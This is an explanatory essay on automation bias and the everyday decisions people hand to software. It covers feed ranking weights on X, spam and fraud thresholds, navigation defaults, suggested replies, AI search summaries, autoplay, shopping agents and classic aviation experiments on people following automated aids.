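# Automation bias and the everyday decisions people hand to software without noticing

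## What it means to hand a decision to software

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants and to neglect other evidence. A driver shows it when she follows her navigation app past two road-closed signs and up to a barrier.

Software now makes recommendations constantly, and often it makes the decision itself. It ranks one message above another, fills in the next word of a sentence, and picks one pair of shoes to show out of ten thousand. Much of this is welcome, since hardly anyone wants to sort their own spam. Whether a particular case is welcome depends on what the person has handed over, how they handed it over, and what they lose by it, and everyday speech is vague about all three.

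A decision settles a question that has more than one possible answer, whether or not it takes much thought. People delegate a decision when they let someone or something else settle a question they could have settled themselves. A driver who waits at a red light has not delegated a decision to the traffic computer, because no single driver could have settled who crosses first. A person can let software decide by asking it to, by not intervening, or by joining a service whose owner has already arranged it.

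Lawyers and engineers usually define delegation more narrowly. In contract law, it is the transfer of duties from one party to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI systems may access on a person's behalf, builds on that idea by allowing a delegation to carry a condition, an expiry date, or a limit on how many times the receiver may pass the authority on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) goes further, calling for responsibility and accountability to be transferred along with the task, and for clear roles on both sides. These standards are sensible for a firm that uses software, but they would exclude nearly all the everyday decisions people leave to their phones, because nobody has written down any terms for them.

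Other writers include harm in the definition of delegation. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) use the word for cases where people outsource more and more of their reasoning and their unaided performance falls over time. That may well happen, although their own results come from a simulation with a rate of skill loss written into it. Whether a delegation does harm is an empirical question, and a definition that assumes harm makes that question harder to ask.

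### By request, by default, by arrangement of others

The most straightforward way to delegate a decision to software is to ask for an answer. A driver who types in an address and asks for a route knows that she has handed over a decision and roughly which one, and she can look at the route before she sets off.

Delegation by default is harder to notice. A default is what happens if a person does nothing. A social media app, for example, shows posts in an order computed by the company's software unless the user chooses another order in the settings, if the app offers one. The user may never have thought of the order as something to decide. Not every default delegates a decision to software, though. A designer chose a new phone's preset ringtone once, whereas the app's software decides the order of posts again each time the user opens it.

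Sometimes other people arrange the delegation. A bank, for example, runs a fraud filter, software that scores each card payment and blocks the ones that look wrong. The customer did not ask for it and usually cannot turn it off. Whether this counts as delegation is debatable. The filter does make one decision for her when it judges whether a payment is really hers, which she could have answered better than anyone. That is why a bank may text her to ask. But she never had a say in how much fraud the bank is prepared to tolerate.

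### Four stages at which software can take over

A person can hand over part of a decision and keep the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option, and carrying it out. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it.

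A drive across town to a hospital appointment illustrates each stage. With a paper map, the driver does everything herself. If her phone displays traffic as coloured lines, software has taken over the gathering. It collects the speeds of cars she cannot see, and she works out what a red line on the bridge means for her. At the analysis stage, the app turns those speeds into forecasts, say 24 minutes by the bridge and 31 by the tunnel. She still chooses, and may take the tunnel because she hates the bridge. At the selection stage, the app displays a single route and reads out the turns, so she no longer chooses between the bridge and the tunnel unless she decides to reconsider the route. In a driverless taxi, the software also carries out the choice by driving the car.

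Software can take over some stages of a decision without taking over the others. Cruise control maintains a speed the driver picked but has no part in choosing the road. Software can also take over more or less of a single stage. It can list five routes, suggest one, or start along one unless the driver objects.

Errors in an early stage carry into later ones. If the traffic data miss a burst water main, the forecast, the selected route and the drive will all fail to account for it. The more stages the software covers, the fewer chances the driver has to catch the error. If she is looking at coloured lines on a map, she might wonder why a main road is so clear at half past eight, but in the back of the taxi she has little reason to look.

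Selection can also go wrong when the data are perfect, because the software needs a standard for choosing among the options. A navigation app can identify the fastest route, but that is the right choice only if the driver wants to arrive as soon as possible, and with a carsick child on the back seat she may not. Tomašev and colleagues list subjectivity among the properties of a task that affect how it should be delegated. When success is a matter of preference, they expect a person to stay involved and keep specifying what a good result would be.

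Software that covers all four stages, for tasks of many kinds, goes by the name of AI agent: an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, without asking at each step. Usage is loose. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, decline to pick a definition and set four conditions instead. A system has to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal, act on its surroundings through tools, and cope with vague instructions across different tasks. In practice they looked for at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step guidance, and for the power to change things on a computer as opposed to merely conversing. ChatGPT Agent and the Perplexity Comet browser qualified. (They add that words like "choose" are shorthand for computation when the subject is such a system, and imply no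 intention. The same holds for feeds and navigation apps.)

The last stage matters more than its position in the list suggests. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. When an agent acts directly, the person loses the chance to reconsider first. How much that matters depends partly on whether anyone can undo the result, which is another of the properties that Tomašev and colleagues list. For example, a person can discard an email that the software has drafted, but not one it has already sent.

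### Choosing how to choose

Delegating a decision is not suspect in itself. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998; published in *Ethics* in 1999) starts from the fact that weighing options takes time and money and can bring boredom, anxiety or regret. People therefore make second-order decisions, which are choices of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them less burdensome. They can adopt a rule, such as never borrowing money, or keep to a routine, like the commuter who takes the same road every day although another would sometimes be better. They can take a small step that is easy to reverse, or just pick, as shoppers do among toothpastes. They can also delegate, for example by letting a spouse choose the car.

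They judge such strategies by adding the burden of reaching decisions to the harm from the errors that follow, a test they call somewhat crude. In the simplest case, the total is the effort spent plus the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do.

Invented figures show how this behaves. Suppose that comparing routes by hand takes a driver four minutes, and that one day in five she still ends up on a road that costs her ten minutes extra. On average that comes to 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes a day. An app takes ten seconds. Let it be twice as bad at the job as she is, and wrong two days in five. It costs her about 0.2 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2 minutes, and she does well to use it. Now put her on the way to the airport, where a wrong road means a missed flight and, say, an hour lost. Her own judgement costs 16 minutes on average and the app about 24. (The two come out level when an error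 costs about 19 minutes.)

Software can be worth using even when it makes worse decisions than the person who delegates to it. The same navigation app can be suitable for a commute but not for a drive to the airport, where a delay could mean a missed flight. Delegating a decision is therefore not a fault in itself, and any criticism has to rest on something else, such as how often the software errs or how much the decision matters.

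The effort of checking counts too. If she checks the app's route against the map every morning, she spends her four minutes again and saves nothing. Delegation saves effort only to the extent that people accept the result without checking it, which also lets errors through. When results are hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues see a choice between a delegate that has earned a lot of trust and oversight that takes a lot of labour.

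Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that delegation raises concerns beyond the burden of deciding and the risk of error. People sometimes delegate to escape responsibility for a choice they would have made correctly. Delegation can also be unfair, as when one parent leaves a child's alcohol problem entirely to the other. Delegating to software is not unfair to the software, which bears no such burden, but the person delegating may still be avoiding a responsibility. For example, a program can write a faultless letter of condolence that the sender ought to have written.

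The account also needs some adjusting for software. In Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's scheme, delegating typically takes little thought in advance and shifts the work of choosing to the delegate. That work limits how often people delegate to other people, since friends get tired of questions. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit treat a delegate for whom the work is light as a special case, but with software it is the normal one, and a driver can ask for another route without feeling any burden. They also observe that deciding whether to delegate, and to whom, takes effort. A default removes that effort too, because a company has already made the second-order decision.

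Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's argument is less reassuring when a company decides for the user. The driver could justify using her app by weighing her own costs and benefits, including her time. A company that presets a feed weighs its own, which may or may not resemble the user's. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit do discuss people for whom society or the law makes the second-order decision, including young children and prisoners, and they see paternalism as arising "whenever there is delegation without consent". The fraud filter fits that description only in part, because the customer accepted the bank's terms, probably unread, and the filter protects the bank's money as well as hers.

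### An ordinary morning

Take an imaginary teacher, Ruth, between waking up and her first lesson.

| Time | What the software does | Stage | Did Ruth ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:40 | The alarm rings at the minute she set | Carrying out | Yes |
| 6:42 | The phone shows two of eleven overnight notifications and folds away the rest | Analysing, selecting, carrying out | No, default |
| 6:50 | The mail provider's filter sends four messages to the spam folder | Analysing, selecting, carrying out | No, arrangement of others |
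| 7:05 | A second video starts when the first one ends | Selecting, carrying out | No, default |
| 7:15 | The mail app offers "Sounds good!" as a reply to a colleague, and she taps it | Selecting | No, default, but she approved the result |
| 7:35 | The navigation app sends her by the ring road | Gathering, analysing, selecting | Yes |
| 8:05 | The bank's filter lets her card payment for coffee through | All four | No, arrangement of others |
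| 8:10 | An AI agent, told to move her dental appointment to next week, books Thursday at four | All four | Yes, though not for Thursday |

The table includes the alarm as a contrast, because it only carries out a decision she made herself. She is least likely to remember the fraud check on her coffee, since customers notice a fraud filter when it refuses a payment, and the filter scored this payment without refusing it.

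The dental appointment is hard to classify because it combines delegation by request, which is transparent, with something closer to delegation by default. Ruth asked for a different week, but the agent also chose the day and the hour, and perhaps whether to accept another dentist at the same practice. The broader a request is, the more decisions it includes that the person never considered, even though she knowingly handed over the task.

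The suggested reply raises a different doubt. Ruth read the two words and sent them, so in a sense she decided, but without the suggestion she might have written something warmer or said no. An observer can't tell from her tap what she would have written, just as they can't tell from an untouched notification setting whether she likes it or has never found the menu.

Judged by effort and errors, these delegations serve Ruth well if she knows roughly how often the software is wrong, if she knows that she is delegating, and if the effort and errors weighed in setting up the arrangement were her own. Any of these conditions can fail. Why do people trust automated recommendations, including wrong ones? Why do they overlook so much of what they delegate? Which delegations would they endorse if they knew about them and had time to think?

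## The small decisions software already makes

Software usually chooses between options by calculating a number for each and taking the option with the best one, or it acts when a number passes a limit. A navigation app compares travel times, and a social media feed compares predictions of how people will react to posts. Someone has to choose what the number measures, and Ruth didn't make that choice for most of the systems in her morning.

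### Ranking a feed

The order of a feed matters because few people get far down it. The software behind X, formerly Twitter, starts from a few thousand candidate posts. The average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Most users will not see a post ranked 200th.

Large platforms commonly rank posts with a formula. A model predicts, for one viewer and one post, how probable each possible reaction is: a like, a reply, a share, a tap on "not interested". The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

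score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. The probabilities are predictions, so the company can check them against what people later do. But no record of past behaviour settles how many likes a reply should be worth, so the company has to choose the weights based on what it wants more of.

X is unusual in publishing its formula for ranking posts. Its code documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can count, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported in August 2026 that X had released 10 to 15 times as much code as before, including the parameters that weigh the different signals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that release whose author used AI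 to help read the code, counts about sixty predictions for every post.

The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the main positive weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists the negative weights as about −31 for blocking the author, −43 for "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post.

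Suppose Ruth opens the app and either of two posts could appear first. One is a photo of first tomatoes from a friend who follows her back. The other is by a columnist she follows, who claims that teachers have an easy life. She would probably like the photo and scroll on. She is more likely to argue with the columnist, but also more likely to tap "not interested" on that post. The table uses invented probabilities, X's August weights, and only three of the sixty reactions.

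| Reaction | Weight | Tomatoes: probability | Tomatoes: points | Columnist: probability | Columnist: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.004 | −0.172 |
| Score | | | 0.307 | | 0.448 |

The columnist's post comes first. If the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for posts by people who follow Ruth back, and nothing else changes, the friend's photo of tomatoes earns 0.8 points for replies instead of 0.2. Its score rises to 0.907, which puts it first. The order flips once that weight passes about 8.5. Ruth's tastes, both posts and all the predictions about her are the same as before.

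X made this change in the summer of 2026. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* relays a July report that Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, had admitted that the algorithm was "missing" data about people who follow each other. In an August post included in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier said that the reply prediction contributed most to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies brought them more of it. He described the remedy as a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, and only for original posts. Bier claimed a large drop in ragebait. The Engadget writer saw no such drop in his own feed, which is weak evidence either way. Stanford HAI's *Your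 ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study suggesting that X's engagement-ranked feed often doesn't give people what they say they want.

X could also have moved the tomatoes up by keeping the reply weight at 5 and making the "not interested" weight more negative than −90. That change would express a different judgement, that annoying people is worse than X had assumed, but in this case it would produce the same feed.

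X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, so the weights alone don't show what the company values. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* uses this to explain why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that circulated after people divided 234 by 0.5. An incoming report doesn't subtract 234 points from a post's score. The weights also compensate for how rare an action is. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 points and the report subtracts 0.0234, so the two nearly cancel. An outsider needs the typical probabilities as well as the weights to tell how heavily X counts reports against likes, but someone at X still had to decide how the two should balance.

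After adding up the scores, X multiplies those of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. If Ruth did not follow the columnist, his 0.448 would fall to 0.336, still ahead of the tomatoes at the old reply weight. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third about 44 per cent, though no post keeps less than 25 per cent. This reduction is meant to stop one account from filling the screen. These multipliers also reflect judgements about how much of a feed should come from strangers and how varied it should be.

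The weights also keep changing. When the company first published its ranking code in 2023, Social Media Today listed a weight of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, relayed another early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned at the time that platforms adjust such weights frequently and that the published ones would stay useful only if Twitter kept them up to date. Twitter did not do so, and the next version came out in January 2026.

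X has revised the weights several times since August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of each new release, reports that the weight for "not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 in a release after 24 November. The weight for a like meanwhile rose from 0.5 to 0.708.

The Knight First Amendment Institute found that the 2023 code did not predict whether a user would pause on a post, and welcomed this because people can't help staring at things they would never recommend to anyone. The August 2026 code, however, gives a post 0.004 points for every second a user is predicted to view it. A post predicted to hold Ruth's attention for 50 seconds gets 0.2 points, as many as the tomato post got from her possible replies, even if she doesn't enjoy it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October Musk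 announced a better model for predicting viewing time and another for finding posts that people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence either has.

Ruth can tap "not interested" to change the predictions about her, but she can't change the weights X puts on them, such as the weight for replies. She can also leave For You, the default feed, though Zvi (2026) complains in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that a chronological feed of the accounts one follows now takes an extra click.

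She could look up the weight if she knew which configuration file to open, but she would not find everything there. Kumari notes that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies. By X's own description, a post with such a label loses its reply points, but the last switch that would apply the labels is missing from the public code. The predictions themselves come from a trained neural network, and for that reason Gregor Wiedemann, one of the experts in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the recent code less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a preference that a network has learned in training does not appear as a readable line of code.

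Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not publish weights in this way, but Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that improvements to recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in one quarter. About 3.5 billion people were then using at least one of the company's apps each day.

### The spam threshold

A spam filter's task is simpler than a feed's because it only sorts each message into one of two places. A model estimates the probability that a message is spam, and the filter blocks the message if that probability is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to block a legitimate message compared with letting spam through.

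Let p be the probability that a message is spam, L the cost of losing a real message and S the cost of reading a spam one. Blocking the message loses a real one with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p) × L on average. Delivering it costs p × S. Blocking is cheaper when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × L, and rearranging gives the rule:

block the message if p > L / (L + S)

If losing a real message is 99 times as bad as reading a spam one, the threshold for blocking a message is a 0.99 probability that it is spam. Of a hundred messages that each have a 95 per cent chance of being spam, about five are real. Blocking them all causes 5 × 99 = 495 units of annoyance and delivering them all causes 95, so the filter should deliver them all, even though nearly all of them are spam.

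The model supplies p, but L and S depend on the person, so two people using the same model can need different filters. A freelance plumber who gets new customers by email might put L at 999 times S, for a threshold of 0.999. Someone whose friends all use a messaging app may think a lost email is only nine times as bad as a piece of junk, for a threshold of 0.9.

Early researchers published how certain their filters had to be before treating a message as junk. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) required 99.9 per cent certainty. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2000) based the threshold on what the filter does with the message: 0.999 if it deletes it, 0.9 if it returns it and asks the sender to try another address, and 0.5 if it only flags it. Moving a message to a spam folder falls somewhere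 between flagging and deleting. It is closer to flagging if the owner looks through the folder every evening, but amounts to deleting if the owner never opens it.

The rule gives the right answer only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 99 in 100 messages with a score of 0.99 are spam. Simple filters of the kind these researchers used tend to be overconfident, so with a threshold of 0.99 they lose more real mail than their owners expect.

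SpamAssassin, a free filter that people can run on their own mail servers, lets them see and change the threshold for spam. It adds up points for suspicious features and, by default, marks a message as spam at 5 points. Its documentation calls 5 quite aggressive and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider with many customers, who will not all agree on how much a lost message matters. Most people now use a large provider's filter instead. A Gmail user can move a message out of the spam folder or exempt a sender, but can't set the threshold.

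Google stated in 2023 that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If it were wrong about even one in 10,000 of them, it would be blocking 1.5 million legitimate messages a day.

The bank's fraud filter uses the same inequality, with L as the harm from refusing an honest payment and S as the harm from letting a fraudulent one through. The customer bears L when her card is refused at the till, while the bank often bears S because it has to refund the fraud. A bank that counted only its own losses would set the threshold for refusing payments too low for her, and she couldn't tell that from one refused payment.

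### Routes and words

A navigation app divides the road network into short segments, predicts how long each will take, and searches for the route with the smallest total. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion et al., 2021) describes the prediction step, in which a neural network estimates travel times for groups of connected segments. Better predictions help drivers, but they don't settle whether the total should count minutes, fuel, tolls or disturbance to residential streets.

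For years Google Maps chose its default route mostly by travel time. In 2021 Google announced that the app would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when it takes about as long as the fastest one. If a bridge route takes 24 minutes and burns 2.1 litres of fuel, and a tunnel route takes 25 minutes and burns 1.8, a driver who takes the tunnel gives up a minute to save 0.3 litres. Many people would accept that trade, and a driver can turn the preference off in the settings or ask the app to avoid tolls and motorways. But Google decides what "about as long" means for an app that, by the company's own count, passed two billion monthly users in 2024.

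Text completion also uses probabilities. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, and the app displays a continuation if its estimated probability is high enough. As with the spam threshold, setting this cutoff involves a trade-off, because a lower one can save more typing but interrupts people more often. Users can usually switch suggestions off, but they can't see the probability behind each one.

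The most likely words are not always the best ones to suggest. An early prototype of Smart Reply, Google's tool for suggesting short answers to emails, proposed "I love you" in response to almost anything. Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, explained in 2015 that people write those words so often that the model could safely fall back on them when its predictions were uncertain. The team adjusted for how common each reply is in general, which made the suggestions more relevant to the message.

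*Smart Reply* (Kannan et al., 2016) describes another correction. The system tended to suggest three ways of agreeing, so the engineers added a rule. If the top suggestions included a positive answer and no negative one, the software would replace the third with a negative one. In that version Ruth would have seen a way to say no next to "Sounds good!", because an engineer had thought she should have one. According to the paper, Smart Reply helped write 10 per cent of mobile replies in Inbox, Google's mail app at the time.

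Some of these rules forbid certain suggestions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Google had stopped Gmail's sentence completion from suggesting gendered pronouns. Google made the change after a researcher typed that he was meeting an investor next week and the software suggested asking whether the recipient wanted to meet "him". The prediction may well have been statistically accurate, but Google decided that the offense caused by wrong guesses would outweigh the typing saved by suggesting pronouns.

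### Search results with a written answer

Search engines have always decided which pages come first. Google now also decides whether to put a written answer (an AI Overview) above the links, what the answer contains, and which pages it cites. When an answer appears, the person can stop there instead of picking a source from the links and reading it, because the software has already done that work.

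According to Google's guidance for website owners, AI Overviews appear when its systems determine that they add something to ordinary results. Google does not publish a score or threshold for this. Users can't turn the feature off altogether, but they can use the "Web" filter to see only links. In July 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said more than two billion people see AI Overviews each month.

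The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 58 per cent of the participants saw at least one. Summaries appeared in 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more.

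People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

Google disputed the study's method and said that the searches were not representative. The summaries also did not appear at random. A person who types a full question may want a single fact and leave once she has it, with or without a summary, so the kind of search probably explains some of the gap in clicks. The 1 per cent figure still shows that hardly anyone who saw a summary opened the sources through it, whatever they had searched for. Some may have known the answer already or checked it elsewhere. The figures date from March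 2025, and Google has kept extending the feature, so the share of searches with a written answer may be quite different now.

### The next video and the next product

When a video ends, autoplay decides that another will play and which one it will be. Someone at the company makes the first decision for everybody by turning autoplay on by default. A ranking system makes the second each time a video ends.

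Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain that YouTube ranked videos by expected viewing time because ranking by clicks had favoured deceptive videos that people did not finish. Suppose that one video has a 10 per cent chance of a click and people who click watch it for 2 minutes, while another has a 5 per cent chance and people who click watch for 8. Ranking by clicks puts the first video ahead, but ranking by expected viewing time puts the second ahead, with 0.4 minutes against 0.2. The change reduces the advantage of misleading thumbnails, but people can also keep watching a video because they are too tired to turn it off.

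Viewers can turn autoplay off on YouTube and Netflix, and YouTube turned it off by default for users aged 13 to 17 in 2021. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had Netflix users disable autoplay. The users watched less each day and in shorter sessions, although they could still start the next episode themselves. The experiment involved only 76 people, and watching less is not necessarily better.

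Online shops rank products in a similar way. Linden, Smith and York's *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003) describes the method that made Amazon's recommendations famous. The method finds items that the same customers tend to buy, then suggests those related to what a shopper has already bought or rated. Advertisers can also pay for a place among the results, so what a shopper sees first depends on both her likely interests and what advertisers spend.

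Amazon's software also makes a choice that shoppers may not notice: when several sellers offer the same item, it picks which seller's offer the main purchase button selects. The United States Federal Trade Commission said in its 2023 complaint against Amazon that nearly 98 per cent of sales go through that button. Shoppers can open the list of other sellers, but Amazon decides how much weight its software gives to price and delivery when picking the offer.

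### Agents that buy

An AI agent that shops for someone has no published formula, and often no explicit formula at all. If Ruth asks for a decent pair of headphones under £60, she sets the budget but leaves everything else open, including how much a good review should count against a lower price. The agent's language model settles these details based on its training. Ruth can read the order confirmation and write a longer request next time, but she can't look up the weight given to reviews because nobody wrote it down.

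Researchers therefore have to infer the weights from what agents buy. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and let agents running on several leading models buy from it. They randomly shuffled the products' positions on the page and varied prices, ratings, review counts, "sponsored" tags and the shop's own endorsements. Because the changes were random, a difference in how often an agent bought a product had to come from the change.

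All the models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed in which columns they chose from most. They were less likely to buy a product with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to buy one that the shop endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings also made a purchase more likely, as they do with human shoppers, but the size of these effects varied widely between models. Two people who type the same request into two assistants may therefore get different headphones because of factors that neither person mentioned. Human shoppers also favour the top of a page, so position effects alone don't make an agent a worse shopper than Ruth.

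Sellers who know these habits can exploit them. In the same study, a second AI system made small edits to product descriptions to suit the buying agents, and some products gained substantial market share without any change to the goods.

Agents can also accept an offer too early. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The models showed a strong bias towards the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Both experiments used models from 2025 in artificial markets, and newer models may have lost some of these tendencies or acquired others. A first-offer bias could explain Ruth's dental appointment, since Thursday at four may have been the first slot the practice proposed.

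## Automation bias: what it is and what causes it

Psychologists first described automation bias among airline crews. During the 1980s and 1990s, airlines gave computers more of the work of flying, including monitoring the engines and reporting faults to the crew. Flying became safer, but crews sometimes acted on a computer's message when nearby instruments showed it was wrong. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the pattern in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). In their view, people use the computer's message as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

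The shortcut leads to two kinds of error, and a spellchecker can cause both. Suppose Ruth types "definately" in an email to a parent, and she accepts the spellchecker's suggestion of "defiantly". This is a commission error, which means acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. In the same email, she writes that the school "severed" lunch at noon instead of "served". The spellchecker doesn't underline "severed" because it is a real word, so she sends the email without correcting it. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

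It is hard to establish that software caused an omission, as that definition requires. People overlooked typing errors long before spellcheckers existed, and Ruth might have missed "severed" without one. To find out whether software causes omissions, researchers have to compare people who have it with people who don't.

### Watching the gauges with and without help

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, made this comparison with a simulated flight. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge moved into the red or their plane passed a waypoint on a map. There were 100 of these events in all.

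Half the students had to spot the events themselves, while the other half had an aid that announced events and indicated what to press. The experimenters warned the students with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

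| Events | Number of events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. On the silent events, any response counted as correct.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. This difference is good evidence that the aid caused most of those omissions. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

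Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other twelve. The two groups' mistakes would do equal harm in total if a mistake on one of those twelve events were nearly twice as harmful as an ordinary one. The ratio may be far higher in a cockpit, but it probably isn't in an email about school lunch.

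On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was right 94 per cent of the time, both in detecting events and in its instructions, but they guessed 81 or 82 per cent. People can therefore show automation bias even when they know the software makes mistakes and don't overestimate its accuracy.

An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) examined what happens as people get used to an automated system. Forty people controlled a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The share of faults the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting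 its failures.

People seem to stop watching a system partly because its reliability is constant, not just because it is high, since the constant level in this experiment could also be low. When participants had only the engines to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

### Proposed causes

Checking takes effort, and people often avoid mental work when they can take a shortcut. If this causes automation bias, people should follow wrong advice more often when it is harder to check. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) which found that people were more likely to trust software unduly when it was harder to verify that it was working correctly. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI system's help. Explanations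 of the AI's answers could reduce overreliance, and people valued them most when the maze was hard and the explanation easy, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

The flight experiment fits this explanation less well. Students with the aid found the session just as difficult as the others did, reported just as much effort, and tracked the target no better. If the aid saved them work, they didn't notice it and didn't use the spared effort for tracking.

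People may also treat the computer as an authority and trust it over a gauge. Skitka tested this by asking 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer shows that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is fine and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how often the computer and the gauges were correct. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

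The average score was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Averages were also close to zero in similar stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, since people who knew what both sources showed did not discount the gauges.

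That conclusion may be too simple. In the plane story, the students fell into two groups that the average obscured, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. They also had the reliability of each source in writing and nothing else to do, whereas nobody tells a driver how often her navigation app is right compared with a road sign. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that professional pilots in a simulator often "remembered" expected cues that had not appeared. If a pilot wrongly believes he saw other signs of an engine fire, failing to look doesn't fully explain his error. The warning may have changed what he thought he saw, or only how he explained his decision later.

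Studies of how labelling advice affects people's reliance on it give some support to the authority explanation. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Romeo and Conti review, 319 people played a game about financial cooperation. They relied more on advice labelled as coming from AI, even when it contradicted what they could see about the other player. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice from AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway, which suggests that people's stated opinion of software is a poor predictor of whether they will follow it.

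Another proposed cause is shared responsibility. People in groups often make less effort because each person leaves some of the work to the others, which psychologists call social loafing. A person might do the same with a computer. In the simulated flights, students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the students answered after the session, so some may have been describing how they had behaved.

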